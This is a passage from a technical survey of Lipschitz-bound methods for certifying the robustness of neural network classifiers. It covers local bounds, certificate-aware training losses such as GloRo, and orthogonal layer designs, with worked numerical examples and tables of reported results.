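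Shi and colleagues (2022) compute tighter bounds of this kind with bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines calculated ranges with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. The ranges depend on the biases, so both local methods use information that LipSDP does not use.

If the ball is small enough that no neuron is uncertain, the network is linear inside it and the local constant is easy to compute exactly. Xu and Sivaranjani show how much tighter the bound can get, using a random 30-layer network whose product bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ and whose steepness at the centre of the ball is 0.0015. As they shrank the ball, their most accurate bound fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and approached 0.0015. The true local constant can't be smaller than the steepness at the centre, so the bound had become almost exact.

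That network was untrained and had only five inputs, so the result doesn't show what happens on an image classifier at a standard radius. Larger balls leave more neurons uncertain, and the uncertainty in one layer widens the ranges in the next. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large.

CLEVER, another method from 2018, avoids this problem by estimating the maximum gradient instead of proving a bound on it. It measures the gradient at random points in the ball and extrapolates from the largest values. This works on large networks, but as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, an estimate from sampled gradients is not a guaranteed upper bound.

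Sampling gradients can miss a steep region, as Network B from the previous section shows. Its score is steep between 0 and 0.1 and flat from there on, with the decision boundary at 0.05. A ball of radius 0.96 around x = 1 reaches down to 0.04, so the steep part makes up only 3% of the ball, and 50 random points all miss it about one time in five. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and the ball appears safe even though it contains the decision boundary. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a steep region can take up a far smaller share of the ball.

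Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certificates for 20 MNIST images, which required a separate bound for each image at each of eight radii, from 1/2 down to 1/256. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the mean obtained from the product bound of 236.43. A global bound of about 38.5 would have given the same mean.

This is a much larger gain than ECLipsE's 50% on the network of Kuang and colleagues, but Xu and Sivaranjani's network was trained with a penalty on the gradients of its outputs with respect to its inputs. They also trained an ordinary network with the same architecture, and at every radius it had larger local bounds and more successful attacks. They report certificates only for the penalised network. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise demonstrated useful certificates from LipSDP on networks trained to be robust.

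On an ordinary network, a local bound should help most where the network is already robust but hasn't been proven so. The smaller MNIST network of Leino and colleagues is a good candidate because the PGD attack rarely succeeded on it at radius 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network is a poor candidate because the attack succeeded on most of the images the network had classified correctly.

### Could a global bound do as well on another network?

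Local bounds have an advantage on a trained network because a steep region far from a point doesn't reduce the radius they can certify there. Leino and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if we can choose a different network. Suppose a local Lipschitz constant is enough to certify a two-class network f at radius ε on every point in a finite set S. Then, by their Theorem 3, there is another classifier g that makes the same predictions on S and whose global Lipschitz constant is enough to certify all of those points at the same radius.

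The proof first shows that points in S with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. If two of them were 2ε apart or less, their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and the certificates would require it to belong to both classes.

The next step is to build g from a Voronoi diagram, which divides the input space into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one point in S. The walls between cells with different predictions form the decision boundary of g. The score g(x) is the distance from x to the nearest of these walls, positive on one side and negative on the other.

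This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving an input by some distance can't change its distance to a wall by more than that. Every point in S is also more than ε from every wall. To see why, take any place on a wall. It is equally far from two points in S with different predictions, and no point in S is closer to it. Those two points are more than 2ε apart, so each is more than ε from that place, and so is every other point in S. The score of every point in S is therefore more than ε in absolute value, as the global certificate requires.

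For the two training examples at 0 and 1 from the previous section, the construction puts the boundary at 0.5 and gives g(x) = 0.5 − x, which is network A with its scores divided by 20. With g, the global bound certifies a radius of 0.5 at both points, ten times the radius it certifies with network B.

The theorem shows that a classifier can have a small global Lipschitz constant and still be certifiably robust on a given set of points, but it gives little evidence about what training can achieve. The classifier g gives each input the class of its nearest neighbour in S, which is often a poor rule for photographs. To match the certified accuracy of f on a test set, one would have to build g from the test images, and the proof gives no reason to expect g to do well on new ones. Leino and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not find such a network.

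The theorem does not help the original network f either, since f's decision boundary does not move. A perfect estimator would remove all the looseness from f's certificates, but it would not make f any less steep. If an attack has changed the prediction for an input within the required radius, that input cannot be certified at that radius without changing the weights.

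## How does a training loss keep the bound small?

Training changes the weights, so it can make both the bound tighter and the network less steep. Penalty-based methods add a term to the loss that increases with the Lipschitz bound, so gradient descent lowers the bound along with the classification errors. The penalty doesn't set a limit on the bound, so the final certificate has to use the bound computed for the trained network.

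The weakest penalties depend only on the weights. Stronger ones combine the margin, the bound and the required radius, so the loss on an image drops as the image gets closer to being certified.

### Penalties on the weights alone

A layer contributes its largest singular value to the product bound. Three penalties act on the singular values in different ways, as a layer with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 shows:

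| Penalty | What it adds to the loss | Effect on 3, 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (L2) | the sum of the squared singular values | shrinks all three by the same percentage |
| Spectral-norm penalty | the largest singular value, or its square | lowers the 3 and leaves the others |
| Parseval penalty | the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ | lowers the 3, leaves the 1, raises the 0.5 |

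Weight decay is a standard way to reduce overfitting, but it also shrinks directions that the network needs for classification. Pauli, Koch and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), using an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Without a penalty, the network had a Lipschitz bound of 96.6 and a test accuracy of 96.65%. Weight decay strong enough to lower the bound to 9.49 reduced the accuracy to 90.58%. Their method, which penalises a tighter bound directly, reached a bound of 8.74 with an accuracy of 96.45%.

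A spectral-norm penalty is more selective. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches the most, and u the unit vector in the direction of Wv. The gradient of ‖W‖ is then uvᵀ, so a small gradient descent step lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. Power iteration gives both vectors, so the penalty adds little computation.

Cissé, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) proposed the third penalty in *Parseval Networks*:

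(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when every singular value is 1, which makes W an orthogonal layer. A matrix with fewer rows than columns can't satisfy WᵀW = I, so the penalty has to use WWᵀ. In practice the singular values only end up near 1, and the errors multiply across layers. If eight layers each have a spectral norm of 1.1, their product bound is about 2.1.

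None of these penalties contains a margin or a radius. They help the certificate indirectly, because cross-entropy is still lower for larger margins. But they constrain the weights just as strongly regardless of how many training images already have a certificate.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha worried that a layer-by-layer bound may be too loose. In 2018 they trained a two-layer network with a penalty on its weight norms and got poor results on MNIST.

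Training cannot always remove this looseness. The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that computes it has a product bound of at least 2, whatever penalty is used in training. Let the network have input weights wᵢ and output weights vᵢ. For very large x, only the neurons with positive wᵢ are active, so their products vᵢwᵢ must add up to the slope there, which is 1. For very negative x, only the neurons with negative wᵢ are active, so their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2. The product bound is the length of the vector of input weights times the length of the vector of output weights, which is never smaller than that sum.

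Leino and colleagues accept that their Theorem 3 does not settle this objection, because the theorem is about the true global constant and Huster and colleagues were worried about the estimate of it. Leino and colleagues responded by training networks with a different loss, and found that the product bound was then small enough to certify many images.

### Losses that contain the certificate

Tsuzuku and colleagues had already built the certificate into the loss in 2018. Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·εL to the score of every wrong class and then computes the ordinary cross-entropy. L is the product bound, and √2·εL is the margin that a certificate at radius ε requires. The correct class still has the highest score only if it led by more than this margin, in which case the prediction is both correct and certified. Since L appears in the loss, gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering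 L.

On CIFAR-10, this method gave a certified accuracy of 38.1% at radius 36/255, according to figures that Leino and colleagues collected from earlier papers. Two other certified training methods of the time reached about 51%.

Leino and colleagues changed the loss and called the resulting networks GloRo Nets. They leave the scores as they are and add one extra class, which stands for "no certificate". Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i and Kᵢ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score alone. The extra class has the score

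y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε ]

Within a distance of ε, the predicted class can lose at most Kⱼε and a rival can gain at most Kᵢε. If the predicted class scores higher than y⊥, no rival can overtake it, and the image has a certificate. Otherwise the network abstains. (A tighter version replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores.)

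The extra class is never the right answer for a training image, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises the network whenever it abstains. The training procedure needs no other change.

An example with three classes shows what one training step does. Their scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Suppose ε is 0.5 and K is 3 for every class. The extra class scores 3 + (3 + 3) × 0.5 = 6, which is more than 5, so the network abstains. The table compares the gradients of ordinary cross-entropy and the GloRo loss. A negative gradient means the step raises the quantity. The last column shows the values after a step of size 0.6 with the GloRo loss, as if training could change the scores and constants directly.

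| Quantity | Value | Ordinary gradient | GloRo gradient | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the correct class | 5 | −0.13 | −0.74 | 5.45 |
| Score of the runner-up | 3 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 2.56 |
| Score of the third class | 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| K of the correct class | 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.79 |
| K of the runner-up | 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.79 |

After the step, the extra class scores 2.56 + (2.79 + 2.79) × 0.5 = 5.35. That is less than 5.45, so the image is now certified. The margin grew from 2 to 2.89, and the required margin fell from 3 to 2.79.

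A real training step changes the weights, which affect all these quantities at once. Each K is a product of spectral norms, so the part of the gradient that lowers K reduces the largest singular value of each layer, just as a spectral-norm penalty does. But its strength varies by image, because the gradient with respect to K is ε times the probability that the network assigns to the extra class. That probability is large for images that lack a certificate and almost zero for images certified by a wide margin.

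Larger scores reduce the GloRo loss only once the image has a certificate. Doubling every score in the example lowers the ordinary loss from 0.14 to 0.02 without making the network any more robust. But it also doubles K, so with the GloRo loss the extra class leads by 2 instead of 1, and the loss rises from 1.35 to 2.13.

The same example shows how GloRo differs from Lipschitz-margin training, which would add 3 to both wrong scores, making them 6 and 4. The third class then gets a probability of 9%, and part of the training goes into lowering it. This doesn't help the certificate, because the third class started 4 points behind and could gain only 3. With GloRo, its probability is 0.5%. Leino and colleagues list it as an advantage that their loss does not penalise an image for decision boundaries that are far away. The difference probably matters more with 200 classes than with three.

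With many classes, the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one can change from one training step to the next, and the GloRo loss mostly acts on one wrong class at a time. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with the EMMA loss (short for efficient margin maximisation), which raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once, as Lipschitz-margin training does. But EMMA limits each increase to the radius that the network currently achieves against that class, up to a maximum of ε, so a class that the network is far from certifying against doesn't dominate the loss.

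Leino and colleagues also tried a version of their loss based on TRADES, a method for adversarial training that has separate terms for accuracy and robustness:

loss = cross-entropy without the extra class + λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the output probabilities change when the extra class is included. It is zero only if the extra class gets no probability. λ sets the weight given to robustness. For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, this version raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 70.7% to 67.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.6% and ordinary accuracy fell from 31.3% to 27.4%.

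### What GloRo training achieved

For their main results, Leino and colleagues replaced ReLU with MinMax, an activation function that takes its inputs in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. On CIFAR-10, they raised the training radius gradually from zero to 36/255 over the first half of training. They then ran the same searches for steep pairs of inputs that they had run on the standard networks.

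| GloRo network | Product bound | Largest ratio found anywhere | Largest ratio as a share of the bound | Mean of the largest ratios found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (radius 1.58) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network had a product bound of 12 million, about 760,000 times the bound of 15.8 for the network trained to keep it small. Training reduced both causes of the failed certificate, the looseness of the bound and the size of the true constant. The bound is now at most 1.44 times the true constant, compared with a limit of about 11,000 times for the standard network. The true constant is now at most 15.8, compared with at least 1,100 for the standard network.

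Smaller scores could explain part of the drop in the constant. But accuracy under attack doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and it rose from 31.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10, so the GloRo network is more robust to attack.

The bound is still somewhat loose. Leino and colleagues calculated that if 11.0 were the exact Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%. The true constant may be higher, so a tighter global bound could add at most 6 percentage points, about half the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

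They compared their networks with two other certified training methods, KW and BCP, which both use ReLU. KW is the method of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. BCP, by Lee, Lee and Park (2020), combines the product bound with a separate range for each neuron. The table gives certified accuracy, and its ReLU column shows the result from the better of the two GloRo losses.

| Data set and radius | GloRo with MinMax | GloRo with ReLU | KW | BCP |
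|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 51.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 15.6% | out of memory | 20.1% |

GloRo with MinMax has the highest certified accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, its seven-point lead comes almost entirely from the activation function, since GloRo with ReLU scores about the same as the other two methods. Leino and colleagues write that GloRo with ReLU matches or beats KW and BCP, but on Tiny-ImageNet it is 4.5 points behind BCP. The comparison with MinMax is still fair in practice, because GloRo works with any activation function whose Lipschitz constant has a known limit, while KW and BCP would need a new analysis.

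MinMax also avoids the looseness in the absolute value example, because a network with one hidden MinMax layer can compute |x| with a product bound of exactly 1.

The bound takes little compute, so training is fast. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 6.9 seconds with GloRo, 47.5 with BCP and 517 with KW, although KW ran on a different graphics card. GloRo needed more epochs, so the total times are closer: about an hour and a half for GloRo, just over two and a half hours for BCP and more than eight and a half for KW. GloRo used 3.6 MB of memory per image, BCP 12.7 MB and KW 101 MB. Standard training used 2.5 MB per image and took three and a half minutes in total, so training a network for certification still takes far longer than training an ordinary one.

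### Why does a penalised bound become tight?

Penalising the bound should make it smaller, but it is less obvious why the bound should also move closer to the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues' explanation is that many different sets of weights compute the same function, and the penalty selects one with a small bound.

The earlier pair of linear layers, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10), returns its input unchanged but has a product bound of 100. It is the t = 10 case of diag(t, 1/t) followed by diag(1/t, t). These layers cancel at every value of t, so lowering t from 10 to 1 changes neither the network's outputs nor its classification loss. But the product bound is t², which falls from 100 to 1, the true Lipschitz constant. Gradient descent on the bound can therefore lower t without increasing the rest of the loss.

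The example is a case of Theorem 2.5 of Kuang and colleagues, the result about chains of square matrices described earlier. By the same theorem, when the matrices together leave every input unchanged, the product bound is at least the true constant of 1, and it equals 1 if every matrix is the identity. Minimising the bound must therefore bring it down to the true constant.

This also holds for linear networks that compute other maps. If one layer computes the whole map and the other layers are identities, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest value it can take.

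Kuang and colleagues suggest that this explains the tight bounds of the GloRo networks. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem covers only networks without activation functions, and it describes the minimum of the bound without showing that training reaches it. With ReLU, the minimum itself can be loose, as the absolute value example shows. Training also has to balance the bound against the classification loss, so it may stop well before the minimum. These limitations could explain why the steepest pair found on Tiny-ImageNet reached only 47% of the bound, although a weak search could also be responsible.

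Kuang and colleagues then used the idea to train networks with a chosen bound. If the loss includes a penalty of μ times the bound and μ is fixed, the final bound is hard to predict. Their method, called the exponential method of multipliers, instead adjusts μ during training. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by the current product bound divided by the target. For example, μ doubles if the bound is twice the target, and it shrinks if the bound is below the target, which allows the bound to rise again.

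The bound moves around the target, so it can end up above it. In the MNIST experiment, one of the 20 networks trained this way finished 0.23% above its target. This does not invalidate a certificate, which can use the measured bound instead of the target.

They trained ReLU networks with three weight layers for ten targets between 10 and 100. The average training loss was 0.0033 with a target of 10 and 0.000000015 with a target of 100. The looser target gave a much lower loss but, by a rough estimate, a smaller certified radius. If every image had the average loss and only one serious rival class, the margins would be about 5.7 and 18.0. Dividing by √2 times the target gives radii of 0.40 and 0.13. The radius shrinks by about two thirds because the bound is ten times larger but the margin is only about three times larger.

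Test accuracy hardly depended on the target, staying between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target in the experiment. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy, but judging by the rough radii, a low training loss seems to be a poor guide to choosing the target. The GloRo loss avoids this choice because it includes the radius.

They also replaced ReLU with a function that turns each value x into the pair cos x and sin x. A small change in x moves this pair by the same distance whatever x is, whereas a ReLU neuron doesn't respond to small changes when it is off. The replacement removes one source of looseness in the bound. With a target of 10, the average training loss fell from 0.0033 to 0.00055.

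### Training with local bounds

A global bound has to cover inputs that look nothing like photographs, so penalising it may restrict the network more than necessary. Training with local bounds is meant to avoid this, but it requires a separate calculation for every image.

For each training image, BCP tracks two regions through the network, both of which contain the true outputs. One is a ball whose radius is multiplied by each layer's spectral norm, as in the product bound. The other is a box that gives a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. BCP computes the worst possible scores over the intersection of the two and trains on those. The method adapts only partly to the image, because the box depends on the image but the ball grows by the same factor for all images.

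In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also made the spectral norms local. They used the box to find ReLU neurons that stay off for every input within the radius. Such a neuron always outputs zero there, so its row in the weight matrix before it and its column in the matrix after it can be deleted. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the product bound.

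An ordinary ReLU neuron's output is constant only while its input stays at or below zero. Huang and colleagues also cap each neuron's output at a learned value θ, so the output is constant while the input stays above θ too. An extra term in the loss pushes neurons towards these constant ranges.

Their appendix gives a small network that shows the effect. Its first two weight matrices are both diag(3, 2, 1), its last is a row of three ones, and θ is 1. The product bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. Take the input (1, −1, 0) and a radius of 0.1:

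- The first neuron in the first layer receives values between 2.7 and 3.3, so its capped output is always 1.
- The second neuron receives values between −2.2 and −1.8, so its output is always 0.
- The third neuron receives values between −0.1 and 0.1, so its output can vary.

The second layer follows the same pattern, and only the third neuron can vary. The deletions reduce each matrix to the single number 1, so the local bound is 1. Without the cap, the first neuron would still count in both layers, and the bound would be about 12.7.

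Huang and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of their local bound comes from training with it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, applying the bound to a network already trained with BCP raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. Using it during training raised certified accuracy to 54.3%. The bound is calculated the same way in both cases, but the gain is six times as large when the weights can adapt to it.

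With MinMax, they reached 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 58.4% and 22.4% for GloRo. Ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher on both data sets. These gains are modest, so a global bound loses fairly little once the network has been trained to suit it.

Local bounds make training harder to run correctly. The reduced matrices differ from image to image, so power iteration can't simply start from the vector it found in the previous training step. It has to start from a random vector, or the program has to store a vector for every image and layer. Huang and colleagues compared the two options on CIFAR-10:

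| Starting vector | Rounds per step | Correct, no attack | Correct under PGD attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
| Stored | 2 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

The first row shows how a penalty can fail. Two rounds from a random vector underestimate the spectral norm, so the loss uses a bound that is too small, and training can reduce the loss while the true bound stays large. Watching the estimate during training would not have revealed the problem. The network had the highest accuracy of the four on both ordinary and attacked images, yet almost no image had a certificate once the norms were computed properly.

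The local bound also takes longer to compute at test time, because power iteration needed 137 rounds on average for one of the layers. Most images don't need it, though. For the network in the last row, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the images, and an attack ruled out another 35.2%. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound, and it certified a further 3.3% of the test set.

### Training with semidefinite bounds

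Penalising the tighter global bound from LipSDP, described in the previous section, should restrict the network less than penalising the product bound. This is difficult because LipSDP's condition multiplies the weights by the multipliers. Finding the multipliers for fixed weights is a semidefinite program, but training also changes the weights, and optimising both together is not a semidefinite program.

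Pauli and colleagues get around this by fixing the multipliers, which they take from a network trained beforehand. With the multipliers fixed, the condition becomes a semidefinite constraint on the weights. They then keep two copies of the weights and repeat three steps:

1. Train the first copy by gradient descent on the classification loss, with a term that pulls it towards the second copy.
2. Solve a semidefinite program that moves the second copy close to the first while keeping its Lipschitz bound small.
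3. Strengthen the pull wherever the two copies still disagree.

This procedure is called the alternating direction method of multipliers. In a variant, the second step enforces a fixed bound instead of penalising it. The second copy then satisfies the bound throughout training, so the guarantee applies to that copy. The first copy satisfies the bound only if the two have converged.

The MNIST result given earlier, a bound of 8.74 with an accuracy of 96.45%, came from the penalised version. It shows that a penalty on a tight bound can lower accuracy much less than weight decay does. But training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56, for a network with 50 hidden neurons and images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Pauli and colleagues tested the network on noisy images and did not report certified accuracy.

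ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, removed the need to fix the multipliers. They rewrote the network in new variables, in which the condition is convex in the weights and the multipliers together. The semidefinite program still covers the whole network, though, and the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

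For larger networks, they split the condition into one per layer and check each only on a small, random set of directions. This greatly reduces the computation needed for training, but a random set can miss the direction that a layer stretches the most, so a valid certificate still needs the full spectral norm. The split also loses the advantage of LipSDP. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that the best value for each layer's condition is the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying the square roots of these values gives the product bound again, which is the quantity that GloRo penalises.

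## How can the architecture fix the bound in advance?

With a penalty, the final Lipschitz bound is unknown until training ends. Building the network entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers instead keeps the product bound at most 1 at every training step. The certified radius of an image is then its margin divided by √2.

An ordinary gradient step would soon break such a constraint, because a change that lowers the loss can also raise the spectral norm of a weight matrix. The usual solution is to train a matrix θ of free parameters and compute the layer's actual weights from it:

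W = Φ(θ)

The map Φ gives a matrix W with a spectral norm of at most 1 for any θ. Gradients pass back through Φ to θ, so standard optimisers work unchanged. Each training step has to evaluate and differentiate Φ in every layer. Brau and colleagues point out that W can be computed once after training and stored, so a constrained linear layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Setting the bound to 1 is a convention. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) get any chosen bound γ by multiplying both the input and the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by √γ. The choice of γ matters little for classification, because the margins can grow in proportion to it.

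### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

The simplest map is spectral normalisation, which divides a matrix by its spectral norm:

W = θ / ‖θ‖

Spectral normalisation controls only the direction that a layer stretches most. For example, the earlier pair of layers, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10), has a product bound that is 100 times too large. Normalising them gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The product bound is now 1, but the two layers together multiply every input by 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large.

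Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer has singular values 1 and 0.5. If ten such layers are aligned, one input direction keeps its length through all of them while the other shrinks about a thousandfold. If they are not aligned, every direction shrinks in at least one layer. The scores then change much more slowly than the bound of 1 allows, which limits the margins the network can reach.

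An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, and so does a chain of orthogonal layers. For a purely linear chain of these layers, the product bound of 1 therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant at any depth.

Layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs need a weaker condition. Luo and colleagues prove that a matrix with WᵀW = I preserves all lengths, but that condition requires at least as many outputs as inputs. A matrix with fewer outputs can at best satisfy WWᵀ = I. It still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps some nonzero inputs to zero.

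### Turning free parameters into weights

Several maps produce exactly orthogonal matrices. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layer (2021) starts by subtracting the transpose, A = θ − θᵀ, which makes A skew-symmetric: swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. The weights are

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

To check this by hand, let θ have the rows (3, 1) and (1.5, 2). Then A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and I − A has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). The inverse of I + A happens to be 0.8 times the same matrix, so multiplying the two gives

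W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6)

Each column has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the columns are perpendicular because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. W is therefore orthogonal, and it rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

The method works for every θ because A is skew-symmetric, which makes Ax perpendicular to x for every vector x. By Pythagoras, x + Ax and x − Ax then have the same length. Multiplying by (I + A)⁻¹ takes x + Ax to x, and multiplying by I − A then takes x to x − Ax, so the two steps together preserve length.

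The matrix exponential also turns A into an orthogonal matrix:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In the example, this is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Singla and Feizi's skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC, 2021) uses this map but must truncate the series. Stopping after A²/2 in the example gives columns of length 1.008 instead of 1. Twenty such layers could stretch a vector by 17%, so a certified radius that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 could be up to 17% too large. More terms reduce the error but take longer to compute.

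Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid the series with a reflection. Their BRO layer has a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows, and its weights are

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Computing W requires inverting only VᵀV, which is small when V has few columns. If V were square, W would always be −I, and the layer could not learn anything.

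None of these maps can produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley map can't produce those that exactly reverse some direction. A BRO matrix is always its own inverse, so a single BRO layer can't rotate the plane by 53 degrees, although two in a row can. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on experiments to show that deep BRO networks are expressive enough.

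Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL, 2022) gives up exact orthogonality for a simpler calculation. It divides column i of θ by

√( sum over j of |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ| )

The entries of θᵀθ are the dot products between columns. If the columns are perpendicular, only the term with j = i remains, every column gets length 1, and W is orthogonal. Otherwise, the other terms increase the divisor enough to guarantee that W never lengthens a vector.

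The table shows what four of the maps do to the same θ, whose singular values are 3.86 and 1.17.

| Map | Rows of W | Singular values of W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | (0.78, 0.26), (0.39, 0.52) | 1, 0.30 |
| AOL | (0.72, 0.30), (0.36, 0.60) | 1, 0.33 |
| Cayley | (0.60, 0.80), (−0.80, 0.60) | 1, 1 |
| Exponential | (0.88, −0.48), (0.48, 0.88) | 1, 1 |

AOL does little better than spectral normalisation here because the two columns of θ point in similar directions. But training can reduce this similarity. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which AOL layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

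### Layers with the activation built in

Other designs make the linear part and the activation 1-Lipschitz together. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a residual block:

y = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its bound is 1, whereas an ordinary hidden layer of ReLU neurons computing the same function has a bound of at least 2.

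The proof uses slope restriction, the property of ReLU behind LipSDP. Let the input change by d and the ReLU outputs by s. Slope restriction makes the dot product of s and θd at least ‖s‖². Writing c for 2/‖θ‖², we get

‖d − cθᵀs‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2c‖s‖² + c²‖θ‖²‖s‖² = ‖d‖²

The last two terms cancel for this value of c, so the output never changes by more than the input.

CPL still needs the spectral norm ‖θ‖, and power iteration only estimates it. Araujo and colleagues' SLL layer (2023) replaces ‖θ‖² with the column sums from AOL:

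y = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b)

D is a diagonal matrix of those sums. The same cancellation proves the bound without power iteration. The full version also has learned weights that adjust the sums.

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer (2023) puts the activation between two matrices. In Wei and colleagues' notation, with P and Q for the two main matrices, it is

y = √2 PᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Qx + b), where PPᵀ + QQᵀ = I

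Here σ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers, and an extended Cayley map produces P and Q. According to Lai and colleagues, the layer satisfies the LipSDP condition by construction, so training doesn't have to solve a semidefinite program.

Ψ lets training rescale the Sandwich layer's neurons without loosening its guaranteed bound. For example, when P and Q are both I/√2 and b is zero, the layer is Ψ·ReLU(Ψ⁻¹x), which equals ReLU(x) for any Ψ. If Ψ = diag(10, 1), the product bound for Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ is 10, as in the earlier example of a rescaled neuron, but the layer's guaranteed bound is still 1.

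### What changes for convolutions

An orthogonal kernel does not make a convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap. The map therefore has to act on the whole convolution, which can be done in two ways.

One approach is to work with the kernel directly. AOL sums the overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel and rescales it, which leaves an ordinary convolution that can be stored after training. SOC applies a skew-symmetric convolution several times and adds up the terms of the exponential series. The result can't be stored as a small kernel, so each SOC layer performs several convolutions during both training and testing.

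The other way uses the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image into separate matrix multiplications, one per frequency. For c channels, each matrix is c × c with complex entries. If every matrix is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal, then the convolution is orthogonal. The Cayley layer and BRO apply their formulas to each matrix. LOT, by Xu and colleagues (2022), instead computes (θθᵀ)^(−1/2)·θ at each frequency.

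A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, so a layer needs about that many matrix inversions or square roots. The resulting kernel would be as large as the image, so the layer has to apply Fourier transforms to its input and output at test time as well.

The wrap-around also mixes pixels from opposite edges. Lai and colleagues reduce this by padding the image with zeros and cropping the output, though cropping slightly reduces the output's norm.

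They compared the layers in a single architecture and had to remove some of the costlier ones to stay within memory.

| Layer | Convolutional layers in the backbone | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | an iterative square root at every frequency |
| Cayley | 6 | a full-size inverse at every frequency |
| BRO | 12 | a smaller inverse at every frequency |
| SOC | 12 | repeated convolutions, also at test time |
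| SLL | 12 | overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel |

LOT can also fail numerically. It approximates the square root with Newton's method, and Lai and colleagues found that the resulting layer may not be orthogonal, even with 64-bit numbers. This happened when they started from a standard random initialisation instead of the identity. BRO has no iteration that can stop too early, though it still has rounding errors.

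### Activations that preserve the gradient

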